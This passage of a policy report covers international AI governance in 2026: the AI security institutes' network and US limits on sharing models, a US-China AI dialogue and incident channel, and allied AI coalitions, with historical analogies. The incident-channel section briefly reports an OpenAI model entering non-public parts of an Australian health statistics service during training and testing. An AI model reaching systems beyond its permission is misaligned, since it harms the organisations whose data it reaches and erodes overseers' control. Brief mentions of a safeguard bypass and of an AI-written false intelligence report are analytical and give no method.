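A senior official said the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before sharing the models with partners, "because they're American companies" (Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). This makes some sense, because a model that is good at hacking may find weaknesses the government would like to fix first. But it puts partners at a disadvantage, because their banks and hospitals run much of the same software.

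Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days between the report of the request and the return of access. The interruption lasted 40 days if counted from the launch of Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, lists Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna as other models released in that time, so even a short interruption can cover several important releases. Anthropic appears to have complied with a request alone, so the White House may not need a formal export rule to cut off an ally's testers.

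American testing is also hard for partners to follow. Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the administration had finalised voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities in August. It had not published them by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Other institutes therefore could not repeat the tests or find out which risks they left out.

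Without early access, an institute can still test models on the day of their public release, but it can't test models that companies offer only to selected partners. It can also test open models to estimate what closed ones could do some months earlier. The AI Security Institute found that two open Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Such tests help a government prepare its defences, but they come too late to influence a company's decision to release the closed model.

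### China's counterpart

China signed the Bletchley declaration in 2023 but has never belonged to the network. Belfield noted in 2024 that Beijing had promised to set up an institute and that several existing bodies could take the role. The resulting China AI Safety and Development Association appeared in public in February 2025 as a coalition of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a government research academy. It represents Chinese researchers internationally but began without a central testing staff like the British institute's.

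Contact with China has mostly been between individual researchers. In April 2025, for instance, scientists from American and Chinese institutions met in Singapore and agreed on research priorities for AI safety. No Chinese body took part in any of the three joint tests. Singapore and Australia ran the Mandarin prompts in the second.

The case for including China rests partly on its models, which people all over the world download. The British institute's figures suggest that these models are catching up in hacking ability, with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. Western institutes can test them without the Chinese government's help, but not before release, when they could ask the developers to fix problems. Chinese regulators already require many public AI services to pass a security assessment, so they can get information that the British government cannot. Shared methods would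 also make it easier to tell whether Chinese and American tests had found the same danger.

Opponents worry about what China would learn. A good test of hacking ability partly consists of instructions for getting a model to hack, and discussing failed safeguards reveals how to break them. American companies might stop sharing models with any institute that passed results to Beijing. Washington would also have to drop its aim of using the network against authoritarian influence, or persuade China to join a body with that purpose. Even if China joined, the Chinese association might not be able to speak for the security agencies that would use the most sensitive results.

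These objections are convincing for early access and dangerous test material. They are much weaker for the rest of the network's work, because the guidance and much of the language data are already public. China could help improve tests in Mandarin, or run the same open model as the members, without seeing anything secret. The network could begin by inviting Chinese researchers to a single exercise, which would not commit anyone to full membership.

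### Two partnerships that met a political break

The International Space Station and the US-China Science and Technology Agreement both outlasted serious political quarrels. They did so for different reasons.

American solar panels supply most of the electricity on the International Space Station, and Russian engines have provided most of the thrust that keeps it in orbit. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, NASA suspended most contact with the Russian government but exempted the station. It had little choice, because it had retired its shuttles in 2011 and its astronauts could reach the station only on Russian capsules, at roughly $70 million a seat.

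When Russia launched its full invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the American company SpaceX could carry astronauts to the International Space Station, but nobody had a ready replacement for the station's Russian engines. The head of the Russian space agency warned that sanctions could bring the station down. NASA and the Russian agency still agreed that July to fly each other's crew members, and Russia later committed to stay until 2028.

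Dependence did not save every project. In the same year, Europe ended its work with Russia on a Mars rover that was supposed to use a Russian rocket and landing platform. The rover could wait on the ground for years, whereas the station had people on board and would slowly lose altitude without its engines. Dependence seems to protect cooperation best when stopping would immediately harm both sides. It also gives each side a way to threaten the other.

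The Science and Technology Agreement had no such protection. The United States and China signed it in January 1979 to set terms for joint research by their government agencies, and usually renewed it every five years. After two six-month extensions, it lapsed on 27 August 2024. The governments renewed it on 13 December for five years, backdated to the day it lapsed. The new version covers only basic research, excludes critical and emerging technologies, and adds rules on data sharing and researchers' safety.

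The agreement's fifteen-week lapse did little visible harm, partly because universities can work together without it. That made the lapse easy to tolerate. When the agreement resumed, it no longer covered the subjects that Washington considered most sensitive.

The institutes' network resembles this agreement much more than it does the space station. Britain needs early access to American models, but the United States has its own testers. Several national institutes and some American evaluators use Inspect, the British institute's testing software, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Because Inspect is open source, Britain could not withhold it in a dispute. Britain can offer skilled staff and useful results. These may have helped restore its access in October, although the White House has not explained its decision.

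Members could make themselves harder to replace by specialising. Singapore could be responsible for languages, for example, and Britain for cybersecurity. A country that left would then lose results it could not easily produce alone. The others would lose its expertise too, so each specialist should deposit its methods and data with at least one other member.

### If the alliance shifts

If the United States left the network or turned against some of its members, the others would have more reason to test models, since they could no longer count on American warnings. Some are already preparing, including Germany, which decided in June 2026 to create its own institute. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) links wider interest in the plan to fears that criminals could use Claude Mythos against German banks. *The AI Governance Void* (Global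 Partners Digital, 2026) suggests that middle powers could work on incident reporting and transparency guidelines while they wait for relations between the great powers to improve.

Participation would probably remain steady, as it did in July 2025. Losing Singapore would damage joint testing more than losing the United States would, because Singapore has led every exercise and ran most of the language tests on its own software.

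Access would suffer most. An institute that relies on goodwill cannot compel a company that refuses, and a contract would be of limited use if the US government forbade the company to honour it. The EU is better placed because its AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a general-purpose model on the European market and fine a developer that refuses. Britain could pass a similar law. Either law might lead a company to launch later in that market, and neither would give testers access to a model that the US government kept in the country. But both would prevent a company from selling a model while refusing to let the government examine it.

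An institute that lost access to a developer's models could recover quickly, since the developer can restore access in a day and the institute can then run the tests it missed. The results would be too late for the original release decisions. Keeping the testers would be harder, because AI companies pay much better and the institute would have no new models for them to study. Regular work on open models would keep the team in practice until access returned.

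### If the United States and China reconcile

Renewed engagement would remove the American aim of countering authoritarian influence, but the network would still have a purpose. Its members would need to know whether a model can help someone attack a power grid, and more of them would probably be using Chinese models.

To participate, Beijing would have to name a body that could receive confidential results and answer for how officials used them. The governments would also need a new legal basis, because the renewed science agreement leaves out emerging technologies such as AI. In the meantime, warnings about urgent incidents could go through the US-China channel.

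Two levels of membership would suit a thaw that might not last. All members, including China, could work on public methods, languages and open models. A smaller group of governments that already trust one another could continue to share unreleased models and dangerous test material. In a first exercise, the United States and China might both run the same prompts on one American and one Chinese open model and publish their scores. Because the models are open, neither government would need the other's permission to obtain them.

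The network would still have no means of enforcement, and China could refuse to publish an embarrassing result. But other members would have the same model and prompts, so they could repeat the test themselves. If relations broke down, the other members would lose China's help with future tests, but both sides would keep the methods, the data and their copies of the models. They could therefore compare new results again as soon as they were willing to talk.

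## The US-China AI dialogue and incident channel

Regular talks between Washington and Beijing would require less of the two governments than any other design. Neither would have to give up chips, admit inspectors or share models. The talks depend only on both governments keeping a policy long enough to attend the next meeting. In 2026 they agreed to hold such talks and to warn each other of AI incidents, but Washington kept its chip controls, so the year was a partial trial of renewed engagement.

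### One round of talks under Biden

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Officials held the first round in Geneva on 14 May 2024, where the Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. Three weeks later, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) argued that the two countries should also set up an emergency line for AI. They did not set one up, and they held no second round of talks before Biden left office.

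Biden and Xi did agree in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts. The promise required little of either country, since neither had announced a plan to leave that decision to a computer. It also does not cover AI that detects an attack or recommends a response. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) cites Lora Saalman, a researcher at a Stockholm peace institute, who saw signs that both countries were building AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems.

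### Two texts from one summit

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to a new round of AI safety talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would draw up a safety protocol, and that the United States could hold talks because it was "in the lead," according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). This reason for talking could disappear if Chinese models caught up. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports another reason from some former officials, who said the talks would give Washington insight into China's progress and weaknesses. That insight would be worth at least as much if China were ahead.

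The talks took place in September, during the trade negotiations that preceded Xi's visit to Washington. China's commerce ministry called them the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After the leaders met on 24 September, each government published its own summary. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both:

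| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree on its establishment |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warning channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

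"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text used the ordinary term for AI. In a dispute, an official who wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing accident could argue that the model involved was not superintelligent, because most researchers use "superintelligence" for AI much smarter than any human.

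Both texts leave out the practical details. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The Chinese summary, printed in full in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible."

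It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent had said a week earlier that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, so the governments may count that meeting as the exchange. If so, the exchange was very small, because Trump and Xi met for about an hour and also discussed trade and Iran, which left little time to compare methods of testing models.

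### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese government reported in writing that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control," according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but did not describe any. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September he had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

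Bessent made the most specific claim the next day, when he told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

Bessent also described the agreement in two ways, first saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions." The first version would rule out an air-defence system that fires at incoming missiles by itself, which the second would probably allow. Without a written text, each military can follow the version it prefers and accuse the other of breaking the stricter one. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has proposed a shared definition of "meaningful human control"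 to prevent this.

### Can talks and chip controls coexist?

On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. It took effect three days later, on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. Xi nevertheless welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had never done for a foreign leader, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

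This could mean that talks and controls can coexist. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, argues in Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that intense competition is why the two countries need diplomacy. The United States and the Soviet Union also negotiated over nuclear weapons while CoCom restricted Soviet purchases of computers.

A less flattering explanation is that the talks are too limited to conflict with anything. Neither government has promised to slow down, open a data centre or sell a chip. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the American free-market think tank R Street, supports the talks partly for this reason. It recommends that the United States identify shared concerns and set up crisis channels, but warns against any drift towards enforceable limits on AI.

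The evidence so far fits this second explanation better. Washington is cautious about sharing even with allies, as its short-lived request to keep new models from British testers showed. It is therefore unlikely to tell China much about the models' weaknesses. Bessent expects the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, but the Chinese summary did not mention this.

Even talks with little substance can be suspended over a dispute. In November 2023 American and Chinese officials held one round of talks on nuclear arms control. The talks imposed no limits on either country, yet China suspended them in July 2024 to protest against American arms sales to Taiwan. It could show its anger this way while giving up little. China may have gone ahead with the Shenzhen meeting because it was hosting a major summit there and had a trade truce to protect until 10 January 2027. The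 meeting therefore shows that one chip rule did not stop the AI talks at a convenient time, which is weak evidence that they would survive a dispute at a worse time.

More ambitious talks would be a better test. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposed that the September dialogue consider how fast the two countries should develop the most advanced AI. An agreement to slow down would conflict directly with Washington's aim of staying ahead. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* suggests starting with easy exchanges of information and moving on to technical cooperation. If the dialogue reaches that second stage while chip controls remain, the case for coexistence will be much stronger.

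### The Moscow hotline and the Chinese military channels

The hotline between Washington and Moscow opened on 30 August 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. During the crisis, one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode. The Soviet embassy in Washington depended on a messenger to carry its telegrams to the Western Union office, as Ruhl recounts in Lawfare.

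The hotline was a pair of teleprinters, because both sides thought written messages were less likely to cause misunderstandings than a telephone call. Staff watched it day and night and sent test messages every hour. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the Liberty, by mistake. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were on their way to investigate, so that Soviet commanders would not mistake them for an attack. A hotline is less useful when the threatening act is deliberate. President Carter used it to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, but the invasion continued.

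China has treated its military channels with the United States differently. On 5 August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, Beijing cancelled calls between regional commanders, defence policy talks and meetings on safety at sea. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. Biden and Xi agreed to restore the channels that November, but they returned slowly:

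| Channel | First contact after the suspension | Time since August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Defence policy talks | January 2024 | 17 months |
| Talks on safety at sea | April 2024 | 20 months |
| Calls between regional commanders | September 2024 | 25 months |

The United States and the Soviet Union kept the hotline open because both feared an accidental nuclear war and neither gained from cutting off contact. Beijing has seen advantages in cutting off contact, because cancelling a channel expresses displeasure without force, and some Chinese strategists think reliable crisis communication would encourage American ships and aircraft to take more risks near China.

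Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing AI dialogue that draws on the 1998 agreement that set up the two countries' maritime safety talks. They argue that such talks can last if meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them. This advice is sensible for ordinary times, but the maritime talks were regular and narrow, and China still cancelled them over Taiwan.

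China may have more reason to take part in an AI channel than in the maritime talks. American ships sail near China far more often than Chinese ships sail near the United States, so Beijing may see maritime safety as mainly an American concern. But an AI model from either country could break into the other's networks by mistake, and the government whose network was breached would want a quick explanation.

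### What an incident channel needs

EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that Bessent gave no starting date for the channel and did not explain how it would handle alerts. The channel would need four things to be useful in a crisis.

**A definition of an incident.** An American near miss shows why an incident is hard to define. In spring 2026, an intelligence report falsely warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). An analyst at US Special Operations Command had produced the report with a language model, and the military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force (Biddle, 2026, *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*). The model had not escaped anyone's control, so a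 definition limited to AI acting without permission would miss a case that could have led to fighting.

A better definition would start from the danger that the other government will misread what happened. It could work as follows:

| Event | Send an alert? |
|---|---|
| An American model in testing breaks into a Chinese government database | Yes, because China may think the US government ordered it |
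| A false AI-written report leads one military to move against the other's ship | Yes, once forces start to move |
| Criminals use a Chinese open model to attack an American hospital | Usually no, because police and cybersecurity agencies can deal with it |
| A new model turns out to be unusually good at hacking | No, but officials could raise it in the regular dialogue |

The first event is realistic. EconoTimes reported that in June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service while it was being trained and tested. The second event would be the hardest to report, because the government would have to admit an intelligence failure to its main rival.

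The incident channel needs named contacts. China's foreign ministry has a department that handles both arms control and AI. The United States divides AI security among the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies, as AsiaOne reports, while the Treasury has led the talks with China. A Chinese official with an urgent question needs to know which US office to call at any hour. AI companies also need a contact in their own government, because they will often be the first to notice an accident.

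Suppose an American model accidentally breaks into a Chinese power company's network at midnight. Chinese engineers find the intrusion at 1 a.m. and trace it to an American address. The developer notices at 2 a.m. and takes an hour to reach the right official, and the government takes another hour to approve an alert. Beijing learns at 4 a.m. that the intrusion was an accident, after three hours of suspecting an attack. The developer could save one of those hours with a phone number it had tested in advance. The channel should also let Chinese officials ask at 1 a.m. whether the Americans know anything about the intrusion.

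**A duty to answer.** Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne, points out that lower-ranking Chinese officers cannot act on their own in a crisis. They wait for their leaders to decide, which may take days. A rule that demanded a full explanation within an hour would therefore fail. A better rule would require only an acknowledgement within, say, 15 minutes, chosen from a few messages that the leaders had approved in advance. Jiang suggests that a government could describe an unusual AI operation as accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. A duty officer could reply "still under investigation" without waiting for a decision.

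A government might call a deliberate attack an accident to avoid retaliation, so an alert should include something the other side can check. For example, the sender could identify the servers involved and shut them down, and the recipient could then see whether the activity stopped. An attacker could still lie, but would have to give up the attack to be convincing.

**Rehearsals.** The Moscow hotline's hourly tests confirmed that the equipment worked and that somebody was watching it. A daily test message could be enough for an AI channel. Twice a year, officials and developers from both countries could also practise with an invented accident, to check whether the translations are clear and the contact list is current. The daily tests would also make silence easier to interpret, because if a contact stopped replying after answering every test for two years, the other side would know that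 something had changed.

### If the dialogue breaks down

The two governments would need the incident channel more if relations collapsed. Governments that distrust each other are more likely to mistake an accident for an attack, and automated cyber defences could turn that mistake into a series of strikes before anyone could investigate. They could more easily do without the regular dialogue for a while, since officials can postpone a discussion of testing methods.

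Participation would be the weakest point. The dialogue grew out of the trade negotiations, so a new tariff dispute could end both. It also depends heavily on Trump and Xi. According to Ng, Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge." A successor in either country might see the arrangement differently. The governments could reduce this risk by separating the incident channel from the dialogue now. A short written agreement could assign the channel to permanent duty officers and state that it stays open when either side suspends other contacts. China could break that promise, but that would look more reckless than cancelling a meeting.

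No one could enforce the duty to answer. If one government ignored an alert or hid an accident, the other could only complain, publish what it knew or stop sending alerts itself. Stopping alerts would leave both worse off, so each government should keep sending them even when the other is silent. Sending an alert also benefits the sender, because it makes retaliation for an accident less likely.

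The channel would be much easier to restart than an inspection system. It doesn't depend on an unbroken record of chips or uranium, so it could carry messages the day it reopened, even after two years. The delay would come from politics, as it did after 2022. Officials could shorten the delay by keeping the equipment connected and letting technicians exchange test messages throughout the break. They would also have to replace contacts who had changed jobs and update the examples of incidents, since two-year-old AI models would be out of date.

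Unofficial talks could preserve some of this knowledge. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, and it continued through the suspension of the military channels. Its participants cannot speak for their governments in an emergency, but they could maintain an agreed list of incidents and standard messages for officials to adopt when official contact resumed.

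## AI projects limited to allies

Several proposals would have the United States develop advanced AI with its allies and exclude China, at least at first. They depend mainly on the second premise, that the United States and its allies act together. Washington strained that premise in 2026. It recruited dozens of partners to secure the AI supply chain, but in June it cut them all off from two of the most capable American models for 18 days.

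### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a coalition of democracies in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. He expects AI to become equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and to be the main source of military and economic power. He suggests that of 100 million such geniuses, 10 million could work on military strategy and another 10 million on making drones. He compares a nation three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing US Marines from the Second World War.

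Members of the coalition would:

- share chips and chipmaking equipment with each other and deny both to adversaries
- adopt compatible rules for testing models, so that a company could satisfy several governments at once
- spread the benefits of AI, for example by approving new drugs together
- defend each other with shared intelligence, cyber defences and drones
- reject AI-powered repression at home
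- coordinate their economic policies if AI destroys many jobs

The coalition would start with democracies and admit other countries that met its standards, ideally until the whole world had joined. Each country would keep control of its own affairs.

Shared values could make a project among allies easier than a treaty between rivals. Governments that already exchange intelligence have ways to protect each other's secrets, and a free press makes it harder for them to break a promise secretly. The coalition would also have most of the world's best chips, so it could delay a dangerous model without falling behind, or offer China a mutual slowdown while it held the advantage.

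The lead may be too short for much of this. The two open Chinese models that Britain's institute tested were only four to seven months behind closed models at hacking. Hacking is only one ability, and American companies have stronger models they have not released. But if the overall lead were similar, a six-month pause for testing could use up most or all of it.

Beijing may also doubt that the coalition is defensive. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), by two scholars in Shanghai, argues that Amodei's proposals serve Anthropic's business and its relations with Washington. It points out that he would ban fully autonomous weapons inside the United States but not abroad. The article is not official policy, and a proposal can serve a company's interests and still be right. But the article shows how a Chinese reader might see an alliance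 presented as a safety measure.

### Belfield's joint project

Belfield would go further and have the allies build the most advanced models together. His closest comparison is the F-35 fighter programme, which Lockheed Martin leads for the United States and several allies. The allies received different levels of access, depending partly on what they paid. He admits the programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

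| Phase | What would happen |
|---|---|
| 1. Agreement | Governments and companies settle the funding and location, and order the next generation of chips in advance |
| 2. Pilot | The project trains one leading model, with strict testing, and gives members access |
| 3. Growth | If the pilot works, members decide every one or two years whether to pay for a larger cluster |
| 4. Consolidation | Chip designers sell their best chips first, or only, to the project, so private developers join it |
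| 5. Agreements with rivals | The project shares evidence with China and perhaps admits inspectors, but China does not become a member |

Belfield compares this project with a private one and a purely American one. Using his own judgement, he ranks it first for legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, keeping the peace and preventing misuse. He ranks it second for security, because more people would have access to its secrets, and last for feasibility.

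His most interesting argument is that a joint project might make China worry less about a surprise attack. The project would have to tell its partners when a training run would start and how large it would be, so the run would be harder to hide than one by a government acting alone. The project could also pass some of this information to Beijing. But it would keep the best chips from Chinese developers, which would give Beijing a different reason to feel threatened.

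Sharing costs is now a weaker reason to include allies. Belfield expected that by 2030 a leading training run might need tens of millions of H100-equivalents and hundreds of billions of dollars. But Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent well over $300 billion on capital investment in 2025 without allied governments' help, and better training methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability. The allies' control of the supply chain is a better reason to include them, since the project would need Dutch chipmaking machines, Taiwanese factories and Korean memory.

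The allies would have little formal power. Belfield expects Washington to consult them but make the decisions itself, and he would locate the clusters in the United States, under American security. Unhappy allies could complain or leave. In theory they could also start a rival project using their own chip industries, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. Belfield considers this a poor second choice, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for their defence.

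### What Washington offers its partners

The existing American programmes are much looser. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete AI packages, from chips and data-centre equipment to models and applications, with help from government lenders. This is a sales programme, and Amodei criticises treating AI mainly as an export.

Pax Silica, a State Department initiative, is closer to a coalition. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, describes its aim as securing supplies of minerals, energy, chips and other inputs for AI. Seven countries signed its declaration in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Taiwan, home to TSMC, and the Netherlands, home to ASML, were not among them. By August 2026 the declaration had 25 signatories.

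Washington did not choose these partners for their democratic values. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates were the eighth and ninth to sign, according to the Hudson Institute (2026). Bloomberg Government's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026) reports that India joined in February as it repaired relations with Washington after a difficult year.

Pax Silica has also become a way to spread American views on regulation. According to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), nearly three dozen countries signed a separate statement in June favouring pro-growth policies over strict AI rules.

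In November the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration. Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* (2026) describes its aims as protecting AI infrastructure and sensitive technology and reducing dependence on foreign suppliers. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) mentions a proposed $250 million fund, enough to have bought about 8,000 H100s in 2025, and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama. It is still unclear who will pay and who will monitor the results.

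The best argument for Pax Silica is that it doesn't need a treaty or shared values. A new mine or a better cargo check stays useful even if two leaders quarrel. However, joining doesn't guarantee access to American technology. Singapore was a founding member, but exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips there since November 2026.

### Dangers that cross the coalition's border

In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Ryan (2026) objects that the risks Amodei describes would affect everyone. A virus designed with AI would spread through member and non-member countries alike. Ryan argues that inspectors need access to the places where the risks are, and their governments may not trust those places. He adds that countries are more likely to follow rules they helped to write. Many poorer countries have weak hospitals and cyber defences, yet they appear in Amodei's essay only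 as recipients of benefits. Ryan would start a UN process on verification and give a body with wider membership the authority to restrict the most dangerous systems.

Supporters of a coalition can reply that a small group can act sooner. Its members are home to most of the leading developers, so they could require tests of those companies' models without other countries' agreement. One powerful country can cause worldwide negotiations to fail, as Ryan acknowledges. In 2001, for example, the United States rejected a draft system for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention after years of work.

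The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates controls on nuclear exports, supports part of this reply. It began in 1975 with seven countries and now has 48. But the Soviet Union was one of the seven, so although the group started small, it was not limited to allies.

The coalition's speed would help most with models from its own companies. It would help much less with a dangerous open model from China, which people in member countries could download the day it was released. Members could start testing it immediately, but they would still need a way to warn Beijing and to ask Chinese developers for changes before a release.

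### How Britain lost the bomb and regained American help

In 1941 British scientists helped persuade Washington that an atomic bomb was possible. Roosevelt suggested a joint effort that autumn, but the British government hesitated. By early 1943 the American project was far ahead, and the Americans had restricted what they told the British. Roosevelt and Churchill restored cooperation at Quebec that August and agreed that neither country would use the bomb against a third country without the other's consent. British scientists then joined the laboratory at Los Alamos. In September 1944 the two leaders signed a memorandum at Hyde Park that promised full cooperation after the war.

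Both agreements were secret, and neither bound Congress. Roosevelt died in April 1945, and the American copy of the Hyde Park memorandum was lost in his files. Most members of Congress did not know about the agreements when they passed the McMahon Act, which stopped the US government from sharing nuclear weapons information with any other country.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 1946 | President Truman signs the McMahon Act |
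| January 1947 | A small group of British ministers secretly decides to build a bomb |
| February 1950 | Britain arrests Klaus Fuchs, a British scientist who spied for the Soviet Union at Los Alamos, and talks on closer cooperation stall |
| October 1952 | Britain tests its first atomic bomb, off the coast of Australia |
| October 1957 | The Soviet Union launches Sputnik, and President Eisenhower promises Prime Minister Macmillan that he will seek a change in the law |
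| November 1957 | Britain successfully tests a hydrogen bomb |
| July 1958 | Congress amends the Act, and the two governments sign the Mutual Defence Agreement |

Britain's own success with nuclear weapons was probably essential to restoring cooperation with the United States. The 1958 amendment let the United States share weapon designs only with allies that had already made substantial progress, which in practice meant Britain. France, which did not test a bomb until 1960, got no comparable help. Sputnik added urgency by making many Americans fear that the Soviet Union was ahead. Britain and the United States had also kept exchanging intelligence under a 1946 agreement, and American bombers flew from British bases. Eisenhower and Macmillan had worked together during the war and wanted to repair relations after their dispute over the Suez Canal in 1956.

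The break lasted almost 12 years. Prime Minister Attlee's government spent nearly £100 million on the bomb without telling Parliament, largely to repeat work the Americans had already done. British tests contaminated land in Australia. The rush to produce material for a hydrogen bomb contributed to a reactor fire at Windscale in October 1957, which spread radioactive material across the countryside. Soon after 1958 Britain adopted an American warhead design, so some of its own work had been useful mainly for getting back into the partnership.

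The restored partnership made Britain dependent again. In 1962 the United States cancelled Skybolt, a missile Britain had planned to buy for its bombers. President Kennedy offered the Polaris submarine missile instead, but the British had to fly to the Bahamas and negotiate for it.

An ally excluded from an AI project could not easily regain access the way Britain did. A bomb design from 1952 was still a serious achievement in 1958, but an AI model from 2026 will be badly outdated by 2032. The excluded country would therefore have to keep paying for new models to stay worth readmitting. A more practical lesson from the wartime agreements is that allies should ask for commitments that legislatures have seen and approved.

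### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

On 12 June 2026, the day after Amodei's essay appeared, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the order also covered foreigners in the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic switched off both models for all customers to ensure it complied. It believed officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, but argued that the weakness was minor and that other public models could do the same things.

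The order made no exception for allies. The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) names Canada, France, Germany, Britain, Japan and Italy, the other six members of the G7. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release. Like the British scientists at Los Alamos, it had contributed to a project that Britain then could not use.

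Some American organisations regained access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 first, according to Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations* (2026). The US government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. In the meantime, it had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department can withdraw access again.

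The EU and several European governments nevertheless joined Pax Silica in late June, while the restrictions were in force. They had little choice because they still needed American chips.

A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere told Axios that governments would work with American technology where they could and "build around what we can't."

### What middle powers are doing

The cut-off strengthened an existing European wish for independence. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes a new EU package to expand cloud computing and open-source AI, and a plan by British defence companies to design a "fully sovereign" model. In November Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said Europe planned seven large computing centres for about €30 billion, as Xinhua reported in *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026).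 The Commission has described such centres as holding about 100,000 advanced chips each, so seven would hold about 700,000, only slightly more than the number of H200s in Hong Kong that month.

CERRE wants the EU to work with middle powers on a countermodel that combines moderate regulation with competition policy to keep a few companies from dominating AI. The plan works best if good models become cheap and widely available, which CERRE considers possible but not certain. If a few American companies stay well ahead, European competition law will not give anyone access to a model that the US government has restricted.

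*Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025) concludes that most of the world rejects a choice between Washington and Beijing, and that the Southeast Asian group ASEAN works with American, Chinese and Indian initiatives at once. The researchers studied 327 policy documents from ASEAN, the African Union, the Pacific trade forum APEC and the G20, using a language model to sort them by theme and then checking the quotations by hand. All four groups shared the same ten priorities, including education, work and climate policy, although they chose different tools.

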